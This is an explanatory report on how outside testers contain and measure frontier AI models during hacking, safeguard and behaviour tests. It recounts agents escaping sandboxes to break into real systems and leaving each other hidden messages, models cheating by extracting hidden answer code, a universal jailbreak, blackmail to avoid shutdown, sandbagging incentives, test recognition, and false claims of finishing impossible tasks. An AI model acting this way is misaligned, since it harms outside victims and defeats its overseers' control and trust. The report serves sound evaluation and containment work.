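Impossible or broken tasks played a part in all three incidents. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, about 22%, yet those tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. UK AISI's faulty instructions made some tasks look impossible, and several of Irregular's runs went wrong after Claude couldn't reach its intended target. Testers can remove broken tasks, but they can't always tell whether a very hard task has a solution. They should at least let the model report that it is stuck, and limit how long it keeps trying.

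### A checklist for containment

Anthropic's rules for outside testers cover much of what follows. The rest comes from the incidents and OpenAI's list of matters to review.

1. **Written scope.** The developer and tester agree in writing on the targets, the permitted actions, the disabled safeguards and any internet access. They give the model the same limits as direct instructions.
2. **Network limits.** The sandbox blocks every connection except the one to the model. If a test needs more, the testers allow only specific addresses and record why. They treat shared internal servers as possible ways out.
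3. **Checks before each run.** Testers confirm that the network limits work, that no fictional name matches a real one, that the sandbox contains no working passwords for real systems, and that the task has a solution. Anthropic also wants the model itself to try to escape under close supervision, preferably inside a second sandbox, and to stop and report if it succeeds.
4. **Live monitoring.** An automated monitor that knows the agreed scope checks the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic as the test runs.
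5. **Stop conditions.** The two sides decide in advance what ends a run, what ends the whole test, and who can approve a restart.
6. **Named contacts.** Each side names someone who can stop the test at any hour. Staff also know who inside their own organisation must hear about early warnings.
7. **Notice to those affected.** The agreement names the person who will warn outside victims, sets a deadline and says what evidence the companies will share.

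The table gives the likely effect of the first six items on each incident:

| | UK AISI | Irregular | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written scope | Might have helped | Would probably have exposed the disagreement about internet access | Unlikely to have stopped the agents |
| Network limits | Would have blocked most of the actions | Would have prevented the break-ins | Failed, because the agents broke through |
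| Checks before each run | Would have caught the faulty instructions | Would have caught the open connection, and perhaps the matching name | Might have removed some impossible tasks |
| Live monitoring | Could have caught the first action | Could have caught the first connection to a real company | Would probably have caught the agents before the break-in |
| Stop conditions | Would have helped only with live monitoring | Would have helped only with live monitoring | Could have ended the test in June |
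| Named contacts | Little difference | Could have settled the misunderstanding earlier | Could have brought the warning from May to the right people |

Live monitoring is the only measure that would probably have caught all three cases, but it acts after a model has started to misbehave. Network limits and a quick check of the connection take less effort, and would have prevented most of the harm in the two cases where internet access was already open.

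Notifying an organisation after a break-in can limit the damage. The organisations that Anthropic reached couldn't have replaced stolen passwords until they knew of the theft.

The checks also take time that testers may not have. Irregular usually gets 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations on several models. A developer that wants safe tests has to allow time for preparation or let the tester prepare before the model arrives.

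### The missing white paper and the new guidance

By 4 August, Irregular was working on a white paper about running hacking tests safely. It later promised to publish the paper but gave no date, and appeared not to have done so by early December 2026.

Anthropic published its rules sooner, on 31 August, and asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with weakened hacking safeguards to commit to them. The rules are specific, but they come from one developer.

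In October, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which lists ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing. The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. In *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, Johnson (2026) calls the document the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing sandboxes for AI tests.

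The agencies advise organisations to verify and strengthen containment before restarting agents. OpenAI repaired its server before it resumed testing on 7 July, but the agents got out again within a day, so the check has to cover more than the flaw staff have just fixed. The agencies also recommend notifying the government and sharing information publicly.

For now, testers can use Anthropic's rules to set up a test and the agencies' practices to plan for an incident. Neither is an agreed industry standard that an outside inspector could enforce.

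### Testing during training

Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, argues that outside testing should start while a model is still in training. "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," he wrote, as quoted in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. He thinks a capable model with harmful tendencies can already do damage during training or internal tests.

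The Hugging Face incident supports him. OpenAI's agents started leaving each other messages in May, during training. The model mainly responsible was never meant for release, so a test scheduled just before release would never have happened. OpenAI later found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication had increased during a training run that contributed to the model. Outsiders who saw those trends might have raised the alarm.

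An experiment by Anthropic also gives testers a reason to examine a model's training tasks as well as the finished model. The company deliberately trained a model on 80 real training tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations based partly on the July incidents, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other companies' systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models behaved as badly. Another AI model simulated the results of every action, so the experiment can't show how often this would happen on real systems.

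Starting earlier is riskier because it means running more hacking tests on unfinished models whose abilities are less well known. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a safety test. Outsiders could instead begin by inspecting the developer's monitoring and training records, which is possible in an embedded assessment and doesn't require another hacking test.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that earlier testing, tighter sandboxes and monitoring all help, but that people will still struggle to build a sandbox that can hold something far more intelligent than they are. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but the agents still escaped through flaws that nobody knew about.

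The models in the UK AISI and Irregular incidents didn't need a clever way to escape, so Chan's concern doesn't explain those incidents. Irregular thinks better use of existing safeguards could prevent most incidents like its own, but says this may change as models become stronger. If a developer can't show that its sandbox would contain a new model, it can remove the network connection and accept a less realistic result, or postpone the test until it has a stronger sandbox.

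## Measuring what a model can do

A capability test can run safely and still mismeasure what a model can do. The model may have too few tools or too little time to show its ability, or it may earn points without doing the task. Careful measurement therefore starts well before the first run and continues after the test is scored.

### From a feared harm to a score

Most capability tests follow roughly these steps, though testers sometimes skip one:

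1. **Name the harm.** The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) advises developers to write down who might attack, what they would attack and every step they would need. Testers can then concentrate on the steps where attackers usually get stuck.
2. **State the claim.** Nobody can test whether a model "is dangerous at hacking". Testers can find out whether it can take over a small, undefended company network without human help.
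3. **Choose tasks that stand for the claim.** Short hacking challenges test single skills. A claim about a whole attack needs a cyber range, where the model has to combine dozens of steps.
4. **Set a baseline.** Testers time human experts on the same tasks, or run an older model whose effects people already know.
5. **Elicit.** Testers look for the harness and instructions that bring out the model's best work.
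6. **Score.** They run each task several times, because a model may solve it once and fail the next time.
7. **Read the transcripts.** Irregular noticed that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini sometimes found a key piece of information and then ignored it. The score alone would have recorded an ordinary failure.
8. **Report the limits.** Testers state what the tasks left out and when they stopped.

OpenAI distinguishes claims about a model's best performance from claims that one model outperforms another. Testers measuring best performance should use the strongest set-up a capable user could reasonably have, while those comparing models should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same for every model.

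METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives an example of steps 4 to 7. METR hires professionals with about five years' relevant experience on average and times them on most of its tasks. It tries a new model on a small practice set, picks a harness and fixes obvious problems. It then runs the model six times on each task in a larger, separate set, so it can't adapt the harness to the tasks used for the final measurement. The roughly 1,000 runs should take about a day, but repairs, restarts and human review usually stretch the work to at least one or two weeks.

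METR then fits a curve that relates success to the time a human expert needs. In simplified form, the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. If β is 1, a model with a six-hour horizon succeeds on 75% of two-hour tasks and 25% of eighteen-hour tasks. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are for people. The model itself usually works several times faster.

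Human baselines are less reliable than they look. UK AISI has timed experts on just over a third of the short hacking tasks it uses for its own time horizons, and relies on estimates for the rest. It first estimated that an expert would need 14 hours to complete its largest cyber range, and later raised that estimate to 20.

### Why a score is a lower bound

One legitimate success proves that a model has an ability, but a model may fail only because the testers stopped too soon or gave it poor tools. The score from a sound test is therefore a lower bound on ability, and someone with more money or a better harness may get a higher score from the same model.

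This reasoning applies only to tasks like those in the test. UK AISI's cyber ranges have no active defenders, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute therefore limits its conclusion in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* to small, weakly defended networks that an attacker has already entered.

Help during the test can also raise a score above what most users would achieve. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, let models submit many answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions from many academic fields. Repeated answers raised the success rate by 25.2 percentage points when the testers told the model whether each answer was right, but by only 9.3 points when they didn't. Such feedback is realistic for many hacking tasks, because an intruder can see whether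 an attempt has worked. It is less realistic for a novice with a biology question, who may be unable to recognise the right answer.

### How budget and harness change the result

The budget is the amount of work testers allow before they stop a run. They usually count it in tokens, and sometimes in steps, hours or dollars.

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models on two simulated networks that the institute built. The attack on the corporate network has 32 steps, and the attack on the industrial control system has seven. The models were released between August 2024 and February 2026, from OpenAI's GPT-4o to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. With 10 million tokens per attempt, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps on the corporate network and Opus 4.6 completed 9.8.

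Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. The person running the model needed no extra technical skill. The best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps. On the industrial system, even the newest models averaged fewer than two steps.

Those results soon became outdated. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole corporate attack in 3 of 10 attempts. It failed on the industrial range because it got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the failure revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of the same model completed the corporate range in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10.

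In the institute's hacking tests, each doubling of the token budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points. If each doubling adds four points, going from 10 million to 100 million tokens (about 3.3 doublings) adds about 13 points, but the next 13 points require a billion tokens. Finding the limit of a model's ability can therefore become very expensive, even though single attempts are cheap. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the average attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the institute raised the token limit from 10 million to 50 million.

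Larger budgets don't help equally everywhere. McFadyen and colleagues gave six models more tokens than testers usually allow in five other tests:

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
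| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The mathematics figure is imprecise because it comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models. The two software tests already had large token budgets, which may explain why more tokens added so little. All ten models that the institute tested on short hacking challenges were still improving at 50 million tokens.

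McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models generally score higher at large budgets, solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. Testing with a small fixed budget can therefore understate the progress from one model to the next.

Testers sometimes have a good reason to keep the token budget small. UK AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens when it tracks hacking ability over time, because without the limit the newest models solve so many tasks that the institute can't calculate a time horizon. It acknowledges that the limit understates what models can do, so the results are useful for following a trend but would be a poor basis for deciding that a model is safe.

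METR (2026) describes two ways to reduce these results to one number. Testers can report the score at which more spending stops helping, or the spending needed to reach a chosen score. The first number is undefined if the score never levels off, and the second if the model never reaches the chosen score. A curve of scores at several budgets avoids both problems and lets readers look up the score at the budget a particular attacker could afford.

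The harness can matter as much as the budget. On long tasks, a model fills its working memory, and some harnesses replace the older material with a summary so the model can continue. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 did better on the company's cyber ranges with this feature. A tester who left it out would have underestimated what attackers could do with the model.

OpenAI also asks evaluators to run its models at least once in Codex, its own coding tool. This is reasonable for measuring what OpenAI's customers can do, but testers comparing models from different developers should check that a harness made by one developer doesn't disadvantage the others' models.

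### What one success costs

Suppose a model succeeds in 5% of its attempts at a break-in, and each attempt costs $200. The expected cost of one success is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate:

$200 / 0.05 = $4,000.

If a model succeeds in 5% of its attempts and each attempt costs $200, a success costs $4,000 on average. That may be a small expense for a criminal who hopes to steal $100,000. If the price of an attempt falls to $20, a success costs only $400, although the success rate hasn't changed. Testers who report only the success rate would miss this increase in danger.

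The $4,000 is an average, so an attacker could spend less or more before succeeding. Twenty attempts give a 64% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64). Reaching a 95% chance takes 59 attempts, which cost $11,800.

Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* reports figures from two of the firm's hacking challenges. In one, a model succeeded in 1.7% of runs at $3.81 per run, or $224 per success. In the other, it succeeded in 4.16% of runs at $40.18 per run, or $965 per success. Irregular argues that testers should treat such challenges as practically solved. UK AISI reports a similar cost for a different kind of work, in which a frontier model found a five-step route to other users' data for less than £150 in tokens.

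Low success rates make these estimates uncertain. If a rate of 1.7% came from two successes in 120 runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 5.9%. At $3.81 per run, one success would cost between about $65 and $1,900.

The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, which an average across many tasks can't show. A model that always solves one task in twenty and never solves the others also averages 5%, but an attacker who needs it to solve one of the other nineteen would fail however much they spent. METR found a similar pattern with GPT-5. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Testers should therefore calculate the cost for each task separately.

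Real attempts may also affect each other, because a failed break-in can alert the defenders, who may then fix the weakness. Irregular accepts that the chance of success in the first few attempts matters more than cost when an attacker has one well-guarded target. Cost is the better measure for criminals who try thousands of poorly defended companies and don't care which one they get into.

Testers can use the same measure to choose a budget. Each success is expensive if they stop runs very early, because the model rarely succeeds, but if they let runs continue too long, they spend money on attempts that can no longer succeed. UK AISI and Irregular both found that the cost per success was lowest somewhere in between. When a model never succeeds, testers should report how much they spent before stopping, because failure after $10,000 is much stronger evidence that the model can't do the task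 than failure after $2.

### Scores that mislead

Five common problems can distort a score even when the budget and harness are good:

| Problem | Usual effect on the score | How testers can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward hacking:** the model earns points through a shortcut | Too high | Search the transcripts for suspicious steps, then have people review them |
| **Refusals:** the model declines the task | Too low | Count the refusals and repeat those tasks with a reduced-safeguard version |
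| **Contamination:** the model has seen the task or can look up the answer | Too high | Use private or new tasks, and check whether the model can recite details before it starts work |
| **Broken tasks:** a file is missing, the instructions are unclear or the scoring is wrong | Usually too low | Have a person complete each task, and inspect those that no model solves |
| **Saturation:** the tasks are too easy to tell strong models apart | Stuck near the maximum | Look for near-perfect scores and very wide margins of error |

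A model may also underperform deliberately, which testers need other methods to detect.

Reward hacking has had the largest documented effect on capability estimates. According to OpenAI, METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours after reviewers found that some of the model's successes came from shortcuts.

The problem was worse with GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In its report on the model, METR (2026) gives three estimates of the time horizon:

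| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Counting the runs as failures may be too strict, because the model might have solved some of the tasks legitimately. Leaving them out removed all the data for several long tasks and produced an interval whose upper end is more than five years of full-time human work. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for work it didn't do, although finding hidden code also takes some skill useful in hacking.

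METR considered none of the three estimates robust. It still judged from the long-term trend and other test results supplied by OpenAI that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones. That judgment may well be right, but it depends partly on evidence from the developer.

Measurement has become harder because test sets contain too few tasks that are difficult for the strongest models. The Decoder notes that only five of the 228 tasks in METR's set take people 16 hours or more, and METR warns that its estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. UK AISI has a similar problem with its short hacking tasks. Only six of them take experts eight hours or longer, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens. This shows that the model is strong, but not how much harder a task it could manage. UK AISI is now building harder cyber ranges with active defences.

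### Testing people with and without a model

A benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks, normally measures a model working alone. To judge whether AI could help an amateur make a biological weapon, testers also need to know what amateurs can do with the model that they couldn't do without it. They can find out with a randomised trial, which assigns people by chance to work with or without AI.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind in a real laboratory. The 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had very little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked on five tasks that represented parts of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but no instruction in how to do the tasks.

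Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. All participants had four hours of training in using AI before the researchers assigned them to groups. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. People with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it. They were also more likely to reach 21 of the 22 intermediate stages the researchers tracked. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

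The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn most novices into competent virologists within eight weeks, but weaker evidence that the models gave no help. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the tasks proved much harder than expected. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A later analysis that combined all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times.

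Computer-based tests had very different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. The models often did better alone than with a novice, so the novices were not getting the models' best performance.

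Part of the gap probably comes from skills that people learn by hand, such as keeping samples free of contamination. But Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the conversations from the laboratory trial and found that the models had often given wrong advice, even on steps that required no laboratory work. They report that 2026 models no longer make several of the most serious mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. A new trial of current models could therefore find a larger effect.

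Newer evidence from trials with people is limited. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which the developer asked 20 novices to write a plan for making a dangerous virus. Ten used its Beam model and ten used Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model. Nobody did laboratory work, and the result was not statistically significant. Reflection concluded that neither model offers novices material help. The trial can't support that conclusion because it was very small and had no group working without AI.

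Trials on people rarely fit into the time before a release. One of the organisers of the laboratory trial, writing for METR (2026), reports that it cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Four new frontier models came out during the trial. The organiser proposes running large trials about twice a year, separately from any release, to check whether the quicker benchmarks realistically measure what a model can do. This would work for models whose safeguards the developer can tighten later, but not for open-weight models.

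Researchers can use the same method for other risks. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a trial that UK AISI commissioned, with 157 people working on hacking tasks. The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026 and compared people at different skill levels to see who benefits from AI and in which kinds of attack.

### What to demand of a capability report

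Much of the advice on reporting comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in how outsiders test its models. A company that asks for strong elicitation may get higher scores to show customers, and a long list of possible errors gives it more grounds to dispute an unwelcome result. Independent evaluators still support the main points. McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at UK AISI, also want scores reported at several budgets, and METR already reviews suspicious runs by hand.

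A reader should expect a report to state:

- **The claim and its limits.** Which harm do the tasks stand for, and what do they leave out, such as active defenders or laboratory work?
- **The system tested.** Which version of the model did testers use, with which harness, tools and safeguards?
- **The budget.** How did the score change as the budget rose, and was it still rising when testers stopped?
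- **The baseline.** How did people or older models do on the same tasks, and how many people did the testers actually time?
- **Attempts and cost.** How many times did testers run each task, how uncertain is the result, and what did one success cost?
- **Checks for distortion.** How many runs involved cheating, refusals or broken tasks, and how would the result change if testers scored those runs differently?
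- **The terms.** Who paid for the work, and who could remove or block findings?

OpenAI's list covers most of this but leaves out the last item, which METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol addresses before giving any results. METR explains that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text, and that the company could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but tells readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

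## Testing safeguards and behaviour

The result of a safeguard test depends on the attacker as well as on the protections. A filter that stops a curious teenager may not stop a specialist who has a week to work on it. A report that a model "resisted attacks" therefore means little unless the testers specify what kind of attacker they assumed.

### Setting up a safeguard test

A sound test goes through roughly these steps:

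1. **Define the attacker.** The developer and the testers write down the attacker's skill, time, money and access, for example an experienced hacker with an ordinary paid account, two weeks and $5,000. OpenAI advises testers to use the strongest credible attack within the budget they have set. A feeble attack makes the safeguards look better than they are, and an unlimited budget exaggerates the danger.
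2. **Fix the version of the safeguards.** Testers record which protections are on. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes several layers against malicious hacking: trained refusals, a fast filter that picks out conversations about cybersecurity, a second monitor that blocks the riskiest answers, and account reviews that can end in a ban.
3. **Agree on what counts as a breach.** The developer supplies requests that the safeguards should block, and both sides settle how to judge the answers. Working instructions are a breach, but a vague answer full of mistakes may not be.
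4. **Let outside experts attack.** Experts can change their approach after each refusal, which a fixed list of questions can't do.
5. **Repair.** The developer fixes the underlying weakness if it can, because blocking one form of words leaves many others.
6. **Retest.** The same experts repeat their successful attacks and try variations on the version that customers will get.

The second step matters because one layer of protection can make up for another's failure. Experts who attacked GPT-5.5's protections against biological misuse got forbidden answers from the model through sustained effort, but a separate filter recognised the serious cases. A test of the model alone would have recorded a failure even though the whole product would have passed.

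Fixed question sets help track changes between versions, but they can miss a serious weakness. On deliberately difficult hacking requests, GPT-5.5 followed OpenAI's policy in 92.8% of cases drawn from real use and 97.5% of artificial ones. Outside experts still found one method that got past the safeguards on every malicious hacking request they had.

### UK AISI's attack on GPT-5.5

Those experts worked for UK AISI, which tested the model's hacking safeguards before its release in April 2026. In six hours, they developed a universal jailbreak that also worked in long sessions where the model used tools.

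OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times. The institute couldn't confirm that the final version worked, because the version it received had a configuration problem. OpenAI released the model without that confirmation.

OpenAI also reports that the final safeguards blocked every serious jailbreak that other outside testers had found and verified in separate campaigns. This is good evidence that the safeguards stop those attacks, but it doesn't replace the missing retest, since the institute's testers might have bypassed the safeguards again by slightly varying their own method.

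An amateur might never have found the method, but anyone who has a universal jailbreak can reuse it or sell it. If an expert charges $300 an hour, the six hours of work cost $1,800, or $1.80 per request for someone who makes a thousand requests.

The incident also shows why the schedule needs to set aside time for a retest. A wrong setting is an ordinary mistake that a developer can correct in a day or two, if there is that much time before launch.

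### The OpenAI–Anthropic exchange of 2025

In the best-documented case of rivals testing each other's models, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal tests on the other's models in June and July 2025. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both also ran the tests on their own models for comparison, and both published their results on 27 August.

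All six models were already public. OpenAI (2025) explains that both companies relaxed some of their models' safeguards so that filters wouldn't interrupt the tests. OpenAI's tests covered four areas: obeying the right instructions when several conflict, resisting jailbreaks, hallucination (stating false things as fact) and scheming (here, pursuing a goal by deception).

Anthropic focused on how models behave in long simulated conversations. According to an unofficial summary of its report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, agents based on Claude generated thousands of these conversations. An automated investigator also examined each model 50 times, for about 100 turns each, and researchers built some scenarios by hand.

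| Test | Run by | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a password secret | OpenAI | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores |
| Resisting jailbreaks | OpenAI | o3, o4-mini and the Claude models mostly held; GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave way more often |
| Answering factual questions from memory | OpenAI | Claude models declined up to 70%; OpenAI's gave more right answers and more wrong ones |
| Scheming | OpenAI | o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates |
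| Helping with drugs, weapons or terrorism | Anthropic | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini helped much more readily than o3 or the Claude models |
| Sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user | Anthropic | Some in all models; the worrying cases were most frequent in Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 |
| Refusing without good reason | Anthropic | o3 about 4% of extreme scenarios, Sonnet 4 under 1% |
| Blackmail to avoid being shut down | Anthropic | All models tried it when given a clear opportunity and a strong incentive |

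#### Refusals and wrong answers

The two reports appear to disagree about whose models refuse too much because OpenAI and Anthropic measured different things. OpenAI asked factual questions that the models had to answer without internet access, and considered a refusal better than a wrong answer. Anthropic counted inappropriate refusals in extreme situations.

Claude's refusal rate varied by subject. On one of OpenAI's question sets, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 both declined about 33% of history questions, but Opus 4 declined 62% of music questions and Sonnet 4 declined 81%. Declining so many questions didn't make the remaining answers reliable, since Sonnet 4 was right on only a quarter of the music questions it answered.

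OpenAI found that o3 and the Claude models had about the same ratio of right to wrong answers on this set of questions. In a separate test with the same questions, OpenAI had recorded 49% right and 51% wrong for o3. A model with the same ratio that declined 70 of 100 questions would give about 15 right and 15 wrong answers. Someone who checks every answer might prefer o3's 49 right answers, but someone who copies answers straight into a patient's file is safer with 15 wrong answers than with 51. The questions are almost trivial for current models with internet access.

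#### Jailbreaks and a faulty grader

For its main jailbreak test, OpenAI disguised each of 60 forbidden questions in about 20 ways, making roughly 1,200 requests, and used an automated grader to score the answers. The Claude models scored slightly worse than o3 and o4-mini, but staff read many of the answers marked as failures and concluded that grading errors caused most of the gap.

In one case, a landlord wanted a polite way to turn away families and disabled people. Opus 4 listed lawful criteria for choosing tenants and explained landlords' duties under fair housing law. The grader marked this as a failure, apparently because the answer didn't include a blunt refusal. The weakness of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 remained clear after staff allowed for such errors.

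Ordinary persuasion also worked. OpenAI told the models to act as maths tutors who never give the answer, then tried to persuade them to give it. Appeals involving prizes and secret missions failed. In the most successful attempt, which fooled all but one of the models, OpenAI posed as a fellow tutor and calmly asked to see a full solution so that it could evaluate the teaching.

#### Scheming and sycophancy

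OpenAI tested for scheming in 13 scenarios it designed with Apollo Research. In one, an agent had to promise a supervisor not to use a powerful tool, then found that using it would produce a much better outcome. OpenAI ran each scenario 100 times and averaged the rates.

Very different models can have the same average rate, as with success rates averaged over many tasks. A model could score 7.7% because it schemes every time in a single scenario, which is a predictable fault that the developer can study, or because it might deceive its users in any situation. OpenAI therefore also counted how many scenarios had a rate of zero, below 5% and below 50%. It found almost no difference between the two companies' models overall.

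Anthropic found that some models at first resisted a simulated user's paranoid or delusional beliefs, but began to confirm them as the conversation went on. A sycophancy test that stopped after the first reply would have missed this.

#### Why it was not a ranking

Each company built its tests around models it knew. OpenAI's staff had developed many of the scheming scenarios and conflicting instructions by looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's own models, so the tests may have missed weaknesses specific to Claude. Anthropic used Claude to score and summarise much of the output, which could have favoured Claude. Anthropic's tools also didn't follow OpenAI's recommended set-up, which may have disadvantaged OpenAI's reasoning models.

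OpenAI's models accept a "developer message", an extra set of instructions that takes priority over the user's. OpenAI left it out of the main tutor comparison because Claude has nothing similar. This made the comparison fairer, but less like the product that businesses use. With the developer message, o3 scored above 98% and GPT-4.1 above 75%.

Both companies also warned that the scenarios were artificial. The blackmail result, for instance, shows that the models were capable of choosing blackmail under strong pressure, but a business can't use it to estimate how often its customer service agent will threaten someone.

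The exchange did not directly affect any release, because it covered models that were already public and OpenAI had launched GPT-5 before the reports appeared. OpenAI said Anthropic's findings generally matched its existing research priorities, so the exchange is better evidence that rivals can check each other's results than that they will find unknown faults. All six models are now far behind the frontier, so their scores are mainly of historical interest.

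### A second deal that failed

By early December 2026, neither company had announced a second exchange. Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reports that Anthropic revoked the special access soon after the first tests in a dispute over terms of use.

The companies later came close to trying again, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, writes that they reached the contract stage before abandoning the deal for unknown reasons. He suggests some plausible obstacles besides the risk of imitation: a tester learns where its rival's model fails, and customers or victims could use a written warning against the developer in court.

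Elon Musk sees that legal risk as an advantage. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* that Musk called in July 2026 for rival companies to review each other's models. He returned to the idea in September. Musk said that if a company released a model after a rival had warned about it, "the liability in that case would be enormous". He is probably right that such a warning would be hard to ignore. But a company can avoid the risk by never letting a rival test its models, so Ehsan doubts that the arrangement can stay voluntary.

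Researchers can still test another company's public models without a deal. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), whose team included researchers from Anthropic and UK AISI, tested models from several developers. Their paper, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, describes cases in which models sabotaged code and helped with fraud. Such testing is easier to arrange than an exchange, but it comes after release, and testers with ordinary accounts can't switch off the developer's filters.

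Common standards could solve some of the problems with comparison. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a joint safety standards body by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The plan involves no government oversight, so outsiders will have to judge whether the body's standards are demanding enough.

### When a model recognises the test

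A model may behave well in a behaviour test because it has recognised the test. Better graders can't remove this problem, which researchers call evaluation awareness. During the 2025 exchange, both o3 and Opus 4 sometimes wrote in their reasoning that a scenario looked like a trap or a test.

The same problem affects tests for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Apollo Research looked for it in a near-final version of GPT-5.5. It gave the model information suggesting that a high score might cause the developer to remove some of the model's abilities or block its release. In one test, the model had an incentive to score below 50%.

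GPT-5.5 scored 99.6% on that test and 100% on both versions of another. It was the first OpenAI model Apollo had tested that didn't sandbag on any of these tasks. But in 52% of the samples where it had an incentive to underperform, its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test of its behaviour, compared with 0% without that incentive. In some samples, it identified the kind of test.

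The comparison suggests that the incentive gave the test away. Few real users tell a model that it will be punished for answering correctly.

The result is still somewhat reassuring. Even if all the wrong answers (0.4% of the total) fell among the 48% of samples without clear signs of awareness, the model would have answered about 99.2% of those samples correctly (1 − 0.004/0.48 ≈ 0.992). If both figures cover the same samples, open suspicion can't explain most of the model's good performance.

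The 52% counts only suspicion that the model wrote down, so unstated suspicion might have influenced the result. GPT-5.5 didn't sandbag in Apollo's tests, but the tests can't establish what it would do with a similar incentive in a situation it believed was real.

A model that shows no sandbagging in tests can still be dishonest in other ways. Apollo also gave GPT-5.5 an impossible programming task, and the model claimed to have finished it in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3 Codex. Apollo saw no deception in its other tests of covert action, and found no evidence that GPT-5.5 was substantially more likely than the earlier models to cause a catastrophe by scheming.

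Signs of awareness are becoming more common across Apollo's tests, appearing in 11.7% of samples for a pre-release version of GPT-5.3 Codex, 17.3% for GPT-5.4 and 22.1% for GPT-5.5.

#### More realistic tests

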